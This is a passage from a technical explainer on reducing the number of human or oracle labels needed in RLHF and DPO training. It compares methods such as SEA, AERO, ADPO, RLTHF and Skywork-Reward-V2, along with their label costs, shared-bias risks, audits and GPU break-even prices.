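Step 3 is for paid labellers, who don't mind reading a poor response. If the feedback comes from users of a live product, both responses should be good, so SEA instead picks a second head at random and takes its highest-scoring response. It repeats this until the two responses differ.

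Liu and colleagues tested both versions, along with a third method that picks the pair with the greatest uncertainty. During training, the version for live users gave the best responses and the uncertainty method gave the worst. But when judged by the quality of the final policy, the version for paid labellers learned fastest, followed by the uncertainty method and then the version for live users. Two responses that both score highly tend to be similar, so comparing them provides less information and leads to smaller policy updates.

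The main experiments trained policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with up to 50,000 labels and three runs of each method. SEA reached the same win rates as passive online DPO with a fifth to a half as many labels. At 50 cents a label, using 10,000 labels instead of 50,000 saves $20,000.

Some of that saving comes from synthetic labels rather than from choosing better pairs. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA labels 30% of the pairs using its own heads. In tests on the smallest policy, choosing pairs with the ensemble beat passive sampling, and adding synthetic labels improved the results further. Liu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that uses the same kind of ensemble to choose the best of several responses but never trains the policy. That method stopped improving once the ensemble had learned all it could from that policy's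 responses.

The same experiments provide a rare test of XPO with an update after every batch. XPO did slightly better than passive online DPO on the smallest policy but worse on the two larger ones. APL, which chooses pairs using the rewards implied by DPO itself, had a clear advantage on the smallest policy and none on the largest. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the oracle, XPO finished ahead of passive sampling, while APL started well but fell behind. SEA was best with both oracles, which makes its result more convincing, although every test used the same summarising task. The gains were much larger with the DPO loss than with two alternatives.

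### Efficient exploration at DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues tested a similar idea on a much wider range of prompts in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The policy was a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts came from an internal DeepMind collection covering writing, coding, maths, science, summarising and other tasks. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The Gemini-based reward model described earlier simulated the labellers.

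They compared four methods:

| Method | Policy that writes the responses | Pair that gets the label | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random samples | Trained once, before the policy |
| Periodic | A new policy every 400 batches | Two random samples | Retrained from the start each time |
| Online | The latest policy | Two of 16 samples, at random | Updated after every batch of 64 |
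| Information-directed | The latest policy | The two of 16 samples with the largest variance | Updated after every batch, with 100 extra heads |

The last method follows the rule in the worked example, but with 120 possible pairs and 100 heads. Each head combines a small network with fixed random weights and a larger network that learns from the labels. Its score is the sum of their outputs and the output of a main scoring network that all the heads share. The larger network learns to cancel the random network's output on familiar responses. It hasn't learned to do this for unfamiliar responses, so the random networks make the heads' scores differ. The extra networks add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

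Unlike SEA, this rule doesn't require either response to score well. It is close to the uncertainty method that came second in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but their version measured the variance in the predicted difference in reward, while the DeepMind version measures the variance in the predicted preference. If four heads predict that one response is better by 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, the variance in the difference is 5, twice the figure for A and C in the example. But all four heads give that response at least a 98% chance of winning, so the label would be a waste of money. The DeepMind rule gives this pair a variance of almost zero.

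Both online methods needed another change to work well. Earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then collapse, and the DeepMind researchers saw this in their own tests. Their policy update raises or lowers the probability of a response $y$ according to how likely the reward model thinks it is to beat the other response $y'$:

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \text{penalty}.$$

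The algorithm applies this to each pair in both orders. Without $\varepsilon$, the two signals cancel. If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning, the signals are +0.2 for $y$ and −0.2 for $y'$. The small positive number $\varepsilon$, which the researchers call an "affirmative nudge", raises both signals so that their sum is positive. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.02, the signals would be +0.22 and −0.18.

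The nudge stopped the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided it, but both produced a worse policy. Asghari and colleagues don't prove why the nudge works. It likely works because making a losing response less likely frees probability that can go anywhere, including to nonsense, and the nudge keeps a little more of it on responses the policy writes. XPO's bonus does nearly the opposite, moving probability away from familiar responses. The DeepMind method doesn't need such a bonus to find variety, because it chooses from 16 samples. To make those samples more varied, it draws each token at random from the five most likely.

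The penalty in the update keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. Since the average moves too, the policy can drift far from its starting point over a full run.

### What the tenfold saving includes

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At $2 a label, that saves more than $360,000.

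This tenfold figure isn't directly comparable with SEA's twofold to fivefold saving, because its baseline is offline training, while Liu and colleagues compared SEA with passive online training. It therefore includes the benefits of fresh responses, the nudge, and the extra pairs that the reward model labels, as well as the benefit of choosing the best pair. The comparison with DeepMind's own online method, which has all the other features, is the fairest test of pair selection. Information-directed exploration outperformed that method too, but by a smaller margin than it outperformed offline training.

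The online methods also depended on a separate reward model. When the researchers instead updated the policy directly from the labels, as online DPO does, their best version improved on offline training but fell well short of their online method. Some of the advantage over earlier work may therefore not come from exploration.

The same simulated judge supplied the labels and the final win rates, so this experiment, like the one on BPO, couldn't detect overoptimisation. A method that learns faster from the judge might also learn the judge's mistakes faster.

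The method would be harder to use with human labellers, because the heads' predictions converge only after training on new labels. In the experiments, new labels arrived after every 64 pairs. If a vendor delivered labels weekly, the heads would stay unchanged while the algorithm chose a whole week's pairs. If their predictions differed on whether people like bullet points, thousands of those pairs might test that same question. A developer could reduce the repetition by choosing pairs that differ from one another as well as having a high variance.

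### The thousandfold extrapolation

Asghari and colleagues also predict that the saving will grow to about a thousandfold, with one million labels doing the work of a billion. They get this by fitting a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

once for information-directed exploration and once for offline training. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ is how quickly the remaining losses shrink. They don't report the fitted values of either.

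The formula does show what the prediction depends on. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match $n$ labels of the better method, and the saving is proportional to

$$n^{\,b/b_{\text{off}} - 1},$$

where $b_{\text{off}}$ is the offline value of $b$. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at one million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$. If that ratio were 10% lower, the saving at one million labels would be about 430 times, and if it were 10% higher, about 2,300 times. A small error in the fit therefore makes a large difference to the answer.

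The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each. One million labels is five times as many, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. Nobody is likely to test the offline half of the prediction with human labels, since a billion would cost $500 million even at 50 cents each.

The curve also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%. The researchers calculate the win rate by averaging the simulated judge's preference probabilities, which under the Bradley–Terry model get close to 100% only if the policy's lead in reward keeps growing. A lead of about 3 points on every prompt gives an average of 95%, and a lead of about 7 gives 99.9%. If a nine-billion-parameter model stops improving before its lead gets that large, the true win rates will level off while the fitted curves keep rising, and the ratio between the curves will no longer measure how many labels exploration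 saves.

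## Choosing which comparisons to send to the expensive judge

DeepMind's information-directed method buys one label for every prompt in its labelled batch, even when the reward model could have predicted it. A developer with a cheap source of labels can save more by not sending some prompts to the expensive judge. The usual rule is to use the cheap label unless it is likely to be wrong.

If the cheap label is wrong with probability $e$, and correcting it would be worth $v$ to the developer, an expensive label at price $p$ is worth buying when

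$$e\,v > p.$$

Each corrected error costs $p/e$. If a human label costs $p$ = 67 cents and a cheap judge is wrong on $e$ = 25% of all pairs, checking pairs at random costs $2.68 per corrected error. Checking only a group in which half of the cheap judge's labels are wrong costs $1.34 per corrected error, and checking one in which 5% are wrong costs $13.40.

Nobody knows $e$ for an individual pair, so each method replaces it with something measurable, such as a model's confidence or the disagreement between several models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Christiano and colleagues were already choosing queries by the variance across an ensemble in 2017.

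The value $v$ also varies, and is close to zero when the two responses are about equally good.

### Letting the policy label its own pairs

The cheapest source of labels is the policy itself. ADPO, the version of APPO that Ji and colleagues built for language models, uses the rewards that DPO implies to predict which response the oracle would prefer. For each pair, ADPO does the following:

1. Calculate the difference between the two implied rewards.
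2. If the difference is smaller than a threshold $\Gamma$, ask the oracle.
3. Otherwise, take the policy's own prediction as the label. Ji and colleagues call this a pseudo-label.
4. Update the policy with DPO on both kinds of label.

(The paper's equation reverses the inequality, but its text and results match this version.) When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every difference is zero and ADPO requests every label. Later, with $\Gamma = 1.5$, ADPO uses the policy's own preference as the label if the policy gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning.

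Ji and colleagues tested ADPO by training a seven-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of 62,000 pairs. The responses were already in the dataset, so the experiment tests the method of choosing which pairs to label, but not online RLHF as a whole. They evaluated the model on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

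| Method | Labels bought | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma = 1.0$ | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma = 1.3$ | 24,000 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma = 1.5$ | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma = 1.8$ | 43,000 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 29.3 |

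With $\Gamma = 1.5$, ADPO used 48% fewer labels than DPO and had a slightly higher average. Stopping DPO early would have achieved most of that saving, because DPO had made nearly all its progress by 35,700 labels. ADPO's higher average comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, it averages 61.7, compared with 62.0 for DPO. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Ji and colleagues say only that ADPO matches DPO with about half the queries, which seems the fairer reading.

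The results at lower thresholds are more worrying. With 16,000 labels, the maths score fell 7.5 points below the starting model's. A pseudo-label always confirms the policy's prediction, so it can't correct a confident mistake. In DPO, the size of an update is proportional to the probability that the policy gave to the rejected response. If the policy is 82% sure of the wrong response, an oracle label would push it back with a weight of 0.82, whereas the pseudo-label pushes it further in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.18. Thousands of such updates could explain the fall, although Ji and colleagues suspect overfitting and unstable training.

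Discarding the confident pairs doesn't work well either. When Ji and colleagues trained only on the pairs they had sent out for labeling, the average score was 58.4 to 58.5, with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Most pseudo-labels must therefore have been useful.

### AERO's committee

ADPO relies on one model's confidence, so it will pay for a label on two equally good responses however many similar pairs it has seen. AERO, the algorithm of Singhal and colleagues, uses an ensemble instead. It takes its 20 reward heads and its way of choosing pairs for the oracle from SEA. SEA decides at random which prompts get synthetic labels, while AERO bases the decision on how much the heads disagree:

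1. Draw 128 prompts and sample 20 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Let each head "vote" for the response it scores highest, and calculate the entropy of the votes for each prompt.
3. Split the batch into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group.
4. For each high-entropy prompt, choose a pair as SEA does and buy a label from the oracle.
5. For each low-entropy prompt, choose the pair on which the heads' average prediction is most confident, and use that prediction as a synthetic label.
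6. Train the heads on the oracle's labels only, and train the policy on both kinds.

During the first eight batches the heads know too little to be useful, so the oracle labels all 1,024 prompts.

The vote entropy in step 2 is

$$\text{VE}(x) = -\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of heads that vote for response $j$. Take a batch of just four prompts:

| Prompt | Votes of the 20 heads | Vote entropy | Label from |
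|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 for one response | 0 | Heads |
| B | 18 and 2 | 0.33 | Heads |
| C | 10 and 10 | 0.69 | Oracle |
| D | 8, 6, 4 and 2 | 1.28 | Oracle |

For prompt B, the sum is $-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$. In one of the real training runs, the median entropy was about 0.41 and a tenth of prompts had an entropy above 1.04, so B would be fairly ordinary and D unusually uncertain.

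To split the batch, AERO uses a method that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating light from dark areas in an image. It sorts the entropies and tries every possible cut. For each cut, it calculates

$$w_0\,w_1\,(u_0 - u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts on each side and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average entropies. The best cut has the highest value. In the example, cutting after A gives 0.110, after B 0.170 and after C 0.166, so the oracle labels C and D.

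A weakness of vote entropy is that it can be high when the choice between responses doesn't matter. If the two leading responses to prompt C were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", the heads would split evenly and AERO would send the prompt to the oracle.

AERO reduces this waste by filtering out ambiguous pairs. It calculates the entropy of each head's predicted preference for a pair, averages the results, and rejects the pair if the average is above 0.6. For a single head, entropy above 0.6 means a prediction between 29% and 71%. In the earlier four-head example, the predictions for responses A and B were 38%, 50%, 62% and 50%. Their average entropy is 0.68, so AERO would reject that pair. The predictions for A and C were 12%, 73%, 88% and 27%. The heads disagree, but each prediction is well away from 50%, so the average entropy is only 0.47 and AERO would keep the pair. If none of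 a prompt's possible pairs passes the filter, AERO drops the prompt.

It is also important that the heads in step 6 are not trained on the synthetic labels. Training a head on the ensemble's own predictions would increase its confidence in them without adding any new information. The heads would then agree more, and AERO would send fewer of their mistakes to the oracle.

### How many labels AERO saves

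Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with passive online DPO, SEA and an adapted version of COPO on three models, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates at the end of training.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Labels | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 40.5% | 38,400 | 12.9% | 64,000 | 8.8% | 64,000 |
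| COPO, adapted | 38.9% | 38,400 | 12.5% | 64,000 | 11.1% | 64,000 |
| SEA | 44.4% | 27,300 | 14.2% | 45,300 | 11.5% | 45,300 |
| AERO | 44.4% | 18,300 | 15.3% | 31,500 | 11.7% | 27,300 |

On the largest model, AERO used 52% fewer labels than online DPO and scored almost four points higher. After 6,600 labels, it had already reached 40.6%, about the same as DPO's final score. However, these are single runs, and AlpacaEval scores can differ by several points when a run is repeated.

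SEA is the better comparison for judging the routing itself because it has so much in common with AERO. AERO matched SEA's final score with a third fewer labels. At 18,300 labels each, AERO scored 44.4% and SEA 42.1%. AERO led more clearly on the Qwen model, where both scores are averages over three runs. On the smallest model, the gap was well within the margin of error.

AERO's advantage could come just from using fewer oracle labels and more synthetic ones. To test this, Singhal and colleagues ran a version that sent the same proportion of prompts to the oracle as AERO but chose them at random. Averaged over three runs, AERO had the higher win rate at every label count the two shared. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helps, at least on the one-billion-parameter model used in this test.

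The automatic threshold is harder to defend. It sent about 46% of prompts to the oracle, whereas a simpler version that sent a fixed share, those with the highest entropy, did just as well with far fewer labels:

| Share sent to the oracle | Labels bought | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| About 46% (automatic) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
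| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Each fixed share had only one run, and Singhal and colleagues think the differences in win rate are probably due to chance. But at $2 a label, the automatic threshold costs about $33,000 more than the 15% rule. Otsu's method sets the threshold only from how the entropies cluster, so it would buy the same number of labels at one cent each as at $10 each. It also always splits the batch, even if the entropies are all low or all high.

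The results also depend on the test. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for length and formatting, AERO's version of Llama 3 8B scored 17.2%, online DPO's 17.7% and the starting model 17.0%, each give or take about 1.5 points. SEA scored 15.8%, below its starting model. The improvement that AERO reached with fewer labels on AlpacaEval therefore doesn't show up on Arena-Hard.

### Spending the budget on a small judge

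A reward head in AERO learns while the policy trains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, instead used a small number of expensive queries to build a judge before training the policy:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 examples of good answers.
2. Use it to write four responses to each of up to 16,800 new prompts.
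3. Ask a GPT model to score about 1,700 of these responses from 0 to 5 and explain each score.
4. Train a separate copy of Llama 2 7B to imitate those evaluations.
5. Score the remaining responses with this small judge, then pair the best and worst response to each prompt for DPO.

The small judge labelled about 15,000 pairs, nine times the number of expensive queries. The policy improved by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, from a starting score of 3.2%, and by 1.0 point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the researchers trained the policy directly on the expensive judge's scores, it improved by less than 0.1 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that a limited budget is better used to train a small judge than to label the policy's own training data.

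What the judge learns depends on which responses the expensive model scores. The researchers first had that model score the 3,000 examples of good answers. Nearly all of these got high scores, so the judge learned little about bad responses from them, and balancing the scores left only 200 examples for training. The policy's own responses varied much more in quality and were the kind the judge would later have to score.

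Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the 1,700 responses for variety. If $f(i)$ is a model's internal representation of item $i$, the aim is to find the set $S$ that minimises

$$\max_i \min_{j \in S} \|f(i) - f(j)\|,$$

so that every item is close to at least one that the expensive model has scored. This raised the gain on MMLU by a further 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with random choice and made no clear difference on AlpacaEval. Although the benefit is small, the rule suits human labellers well, because it needs no answers to earlier questions and a vendor can label the whole set in one delivery.

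Buying more evaluations didn't reliably help. Increasing the number from 1,700 to 4,800 made the small judge more accurate, but the policy's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 1.2–1.3 points to 0.7–0.9. Chen and colleagues compare this to overoptimisation, though results varied enough between runs that the drop may be due to chance. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, performance fell as the small judge labelled more of the data. Its labels apparently improved some of the policy's abilities and harmed others.

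Current API prices have weakened the case for this method when the expensive judge is a language model. If one score costs half as much as the two-call labels priced earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra could score all 67,200 responses for about $3,300, and GPT-6 Luna could for about $40. The method makes more sense when the judge is a person.

### Sending people the labels that look wrong

A developer can also have a general model label everything and pay people to correct its labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4o on two public datasets, Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts.

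They find the likely mistakes by training a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and scoring the same pairs with it. The reward gap for each pair is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other. A label fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other labels if its gap is large and positive, but not if the gap is near zero or below. Sorted from largest to smallest, the gaps form a curve that falls steeply, flattens out and then falls steeply again. They call the first bend the elbow and the second the knee.

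Suppose the elbow is at a gap of 3. A round then works like this:

1. Accept labels with a gap above 3.
2. Reverse labels with a gap below −3, because the reward model contradicts them so strongly.
3. Have people label pairs with gaps from −3 upwards until the round's budget runs out.
4. Train a new reward model on the human labels and on the AI labels well to the left of the knee.
5. Recalculate the gaps and start again.

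Each round collects human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. After the last round, the final reward model labels the full dataset, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO.

| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, share of dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted correction | 89.6% | 88.0% |
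| Policy's win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy's win rate, same number of random corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy's win rate, targeted corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Policy's win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. For the dialogue data, 6% is about 9,700 of the 161,000 labels. At 67 cents each, those would cost about $6,500, compared with $108,000 for the full set.

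In each new training set, Xu and colleagues repeated every human label four times and left out many of the AI labels close to the knee. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on the dialogue data only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The human labels had little effect because there were so many uncorrected AI labels. Timing mattered less, although several rounds of correction beat a single large one by up to 4.2 points. Xu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from very small rounds and recommend about two rounds, which would fit a human labelling contract.

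Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels in this experiment before using them as the correct answers throughout. They thought many of the original labels were mistaken, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Each targeted label therefore contains information from the entire human dataset, not just one person's judgement. The altered labels are also easier for a reward model to learn, because the ones a reward model couldn't predict have already been reversed. Real annotators agree with one another on only about three-quarters of summary pairs, so 6–7% of the labels would probably not be enough if they came straight from people.

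### Curating millions of public pairs

The largest project of this kind produced the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. At the pace given earlier, their annotators could have labelled only around 100,000 in nine months, so there are more than 200 accepted pairs for every human label.

The first of the work's two stages covered about a million pairs. People checked a small set of labels, and a reward model trained on AI labels predicted them. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, the researchers searched for eight similar unlabelled pairs. When it was right, they searched for $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability it gave the right answer. That is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples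 in their instructions. The researchers repeated this eight times, so most of the new labels went to the kinds of comparison that the reward model predicted wrongly or with the least confidence.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. Each public label had to agree with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels, and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the panel of language models.

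An early version of the dataset had 16 million pairs, but adding 12 million of them without curation didn't improve the reward model at all. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Extra labels evidently help very little when they repeat the same mistakes or cover the same easy cases.

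Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured what each kind of checking contributed in one early round. They averaged the scores over several tests of reward models.

| Curation method | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | +0.1 |
| People, in the same experiment | +2.3 |
| People who see only the prompt and two responses | +0.4 |
| People who also see AI-written notes on what to look for | +1.1 |
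| People who also use search engines and AI tools | +3.2 |

The last three rows come from a separate experiment with different pairs. In that experiment, quick human judgements improved the reward model only slightly more than AI judgements did. Most of the benefit came from people checking facts and running code, which takes longer and costs more. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' instructions was a cheap partial substitute; it gained 0.9 points over language models alone.

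The project also reversed the labels on 14 million of the rejected pairs and trained on them, which raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The researchers didn't check the reversed labels by hand and warn that some may be wrong.

### When every cheap source makes the same mistake

Every method here looks for errors through some kind of inconsistency, so none can find a consistent error. Suppose that in AERO's first 1,024 oracle labels, the longer response happens to be better most of the time. All 20 heads may learn to prefer length. If they do, they will vote unanimously for the longest response, the vote entropy will be zero, and AERO will accept their choice even when that response is worse. It will therefore seldom send the oracle the pairs that would reveal the mistake.

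AERO's figures suggest that the heads often make the same errors. In a separate run of 100 batches, Singhal and colleagues asked the oracle about all 6,381 pairs that had received synthetic labels. The oracle agreed with 76.4% of those labels, even though AERO had picked prompts on which the heads mostly agreed and, for each prompt, the pair they were surest about. If 20 heads made independent errors and each was right 76% of the time, their majority verdict would be right about 99% of the time, so their errors must overlap heavily. Such overlap is to be expected because all 20 heads share an underlying network and learn from the same labels.

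Some of these errors may be harmless. The oracle never labels a pair a tie, so some of the disagreement is probably over pairs with no real difference in quality. The policy also improved despite the errors, as the earlier experiments with flipped labels suggested it would. But if the same error rate held in the main experiment, about 23,500 of its 99,700 synthetic labels were wrong, and errors that the labels share don't cancel out.

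| Method | Labels it uses without checking | An error that would get through |
|---|---|---|
| ADPO | Pairs on which the policy is at least 82% confident | A bad habit that the policy already has |
| AERO | Prompts with low vote entropy | A flaw in the network under all the heads |
| Small judge | Nearly everything after the first 1,700 scores | A bias of the GPT model that taught it |
| RLTHF | Pairs with a reward gap above the elbow | A consistent bias in GPT-4o's labels |
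| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Public labels that agree with two reward models | A bias that the label and both models share |

This problem is especially awkward for RLTHF. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the more detailed answer, the reward model learns to treat detail as a strong sign of quality and gives large positive gaps to the pairs that GPT-4o mislabelled for this reason. A more consistent bias therefore makes these labels look more trustworthy. If GPT-4o occasionally prefers a short, accurate answer, that correct label gets a negative gap, and RLTHF may even reverse it.

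### Auditing the confident labels

A developer can catch shared errors by sending the expensive judge a random sample of the pairs the algorithm would not have sent. The sample has to be random because any rule based on the cheap source's uncertainty would skip the same pairs.

Auditing synthetic labels can take fairly few extra oracle queries. In AERO's main experiment, each run on the smallest model used about 33,000 synthetic labels and 27,000 oracle labels. Auditing 5% of the synthetic labels would increase the run's oracle queries by about 1,700, or 6%. Checking 770 synthetic labels is enough to estimate an error rate of 24% to within three points.

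Finding a mistake that affects only one kind of prompt is harder. Before trusting GPT-4o's labels in the region where the reward model is confident, Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample from that region amounting to less than 0.1% of the dataset. For the dialogue data that is at most 161 pairs, which would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the whole task. But if 1% of the confident pairs concerned medication, say, and GPT-4o got all of them wrong, the sample would include fewer than two of them on average, and one time in five it would include none. A developer who knows which topics are risky can sample each of them separately. Pairs in which the winning response is much longer are also worth sampling separately, since length is a common source of bias.

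The audit labels can improve training as well as measure errors. Singhal and colleagues used theirs only for evaluation, but adding them to the heads' training data would show the heads some of the mistakes on which they all agree. A developer can also correct the policy's loss directly. If the audit selects each cheap pair with probability $q$, the corrected loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cheap}} + \frac{A}{q}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{cheap}}\big),$$

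where $A$ is 1 if the audit selected the pair and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the loss on the oracle's labels, however biased the cheap labels are. The price is extra noise. With a 5% audit, each correction counts twenty times over, so a few unusual pairs can have a large effect on an update.

An audit misses errors that the auditor also makes. If GPT-4o and the expensive judge both favour detailed answers, they will agree on pairs mislabelled for that reason, and the audit will underestimate the error rate. Checking against known answers avoids this problem for maths and code. For other prompts, the auditors should probably be people who judge each pair before seeing any model's choice.

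## When saved labels pay for the extra computation

A label-saving algorithm reduces labeling costs but uses more GPU time because it generates extra responses, scores them and trains an ensemble. This saves money only if the avoided labels would have cost more than the extra computation. Singhal and colleagues give the figures needed to check this for AERO. The table shows totals for three runs of each method on a one-billion-parameter model.

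| Method | Oracle labels | Responses generated | GPU-hours | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERO | 81,800 | 3,840,000 | 160 | 27 |
| SEA | 135,900 | 3,840,000 | 170 | 28 |
| COPO, adapted | 192,000 | 576,000 | 100 | 17 |
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 384,000 | 67 | 11 |

AERO generated ten times as many responses as online DPO but used only 2.4 times as many GPU-hours, so generating responses in bulk evidently takes little GPU time compared with the rest of the training loop. Even if generating the extra responses accounted for all of AERO's extra GPU time, each one took about a tenth of a second.

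### The break-even price

Suppose one method uses $\Delta H$ more GPU-hours than another and $\Delta L$ fewer labels. If a GPU-hour costs $g$, the two methods cost the same when the price of a label is

$$p^* = \frac{g\,\Delta H}{\Delta L}.$$

AERO uses 93 more GPU-hours than online DPO but 110,200 fewer labels. At $2 per GPU-hour, it breaks even when a label costs about $0.0017. The next table shows how much AERO saves over the three runs at the label prices from earlier. A minus sign means AERO costs more.

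| Oracle | Price per label | GPU-hour at $1 | GPU-hour at $2 | GPU-hour at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | $0.0001 | −$82 | −$175 | −$361 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | $0.0002 | −$71 | −$164 | −$350 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 1,000 reasoning tokens per call | $0.0012 | $39 | −$54 | −$240 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 reasoning tokens per call | $0.098 | $10,700 | $10,600 | $10,400 |
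| People, short comparisons | $0.50 | $55,000 | $54,900 | $54,700 |
| People, longer comparisons | $2 | $220,300 | $220,200 | $220,000 |

The price of a GPU matters only for the cheapest oracles. With human labels, quadrupling the GPU price changes the saving by less than 1%.

SEA saves only about half as many labels as AERO and uses slightly more computation, so it breaks even at a higher label price, about $0.0037 when a GPU-hour costs $2. A developer who already runs SEA can add AERO's routing at any label price, because the routing reuses scores that SEA already computes. COPO used as many labels as online DPO, so its extra computation is justified only if it produces a better policy.

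A larger policy raises the break-even price. If the extra computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, AERO would break even at about 1.4 cents a label for a policy with eight billion parameters and about 12 cents for one with 70 billion. At 70 billion, AERO would lose a little money with GPT-6.2 Astra as the oracle but still save a great deal with human labelers. These estimates are rough. They probably overstate the cost of the ensemble, which needn't grow with the policy, but longer responses would raise the cost.

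AERO takes 16 hours longer per run than online DPO when labels arrive almost instantly, but it could finish sooner when people do the labelling. Suppose twenty labellers each judge a pair every two minutes while the GPUs are idle. They would need about 107 hours to label the 64,000 pairs in an online DPO run and 45 hours for AERO's 27,300. With computing time added, online DPO would take about 118 hours and AERO about 72.

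### Equal rounds, unequal policies

The calculation so far compares runs of 500 rounds each, but AERO's policy had the higher win rate at the end, so part of its extra computation went toward improving the policy.

Singhal and colleagues also plot win rate against GPU-hours, which allows a fairer comparison. Online DPO leads at first, but AERO catches up at about 12 GPU-hours per run and stays ahead from then on. If each method's rounds all take about the same time, AERO had used roughly 6,000 labels by that point and online DPO roughly 34,000.

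So the break-even price depends on how good a policy the developer wants. Online DPO needs less computation to reach a win rate below the crossing point, so AERO saves money there only if labels are expensive enough. Above that point, AERO needs both less computation and fewer labels, so it is cheaper at any label price. The losses in the table apply to a developer who runs both methods for 500 rounds and places no value on the better policy.

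Results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, are similar. Online DPO scored 10.2% after 300 rounds, using 38,400 labels and about 13 GPU-hours. AERO scored 10.0% after 100 rounds, using 5,700 labels and about 11 GPU-hours. These scores come from single runs, and even three-run averages had standard errors of about half a point at the end of training, so the scores are weak evidence for the exact crossing point.

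Asghari and colleagues don't report GPU-hours for DeepMind's information-directed method, but the number of responses can be calculated from their settings. At 2,048 responses per round, training on 20,000 labels takes about 640,000 responses. The offline method generates two responses for each of its 200,000 labels and another two per prompt while it optimises the policy, for a total of 800,000. Although the information-directed method generates far more responses per label, it matched the offline method's win rate with a tenth of the labels and a fifth fewer responses overall.

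### When choosing pairs saves nothing

Extra computation isn't worth its cost unless it reduces the number of labels, however expensive the labels are. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with APL, the method that had lost its advantage on larger policies in the SEA experiments. The paper's version of APL first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit rewards.

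They trained models with up to seven billion parameters, using several reward models and the GPT-5 family as judges, and found no consistent advantage for APL. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random pairs did better on all three policies:

| Policy | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with APL |
|---|---|---|
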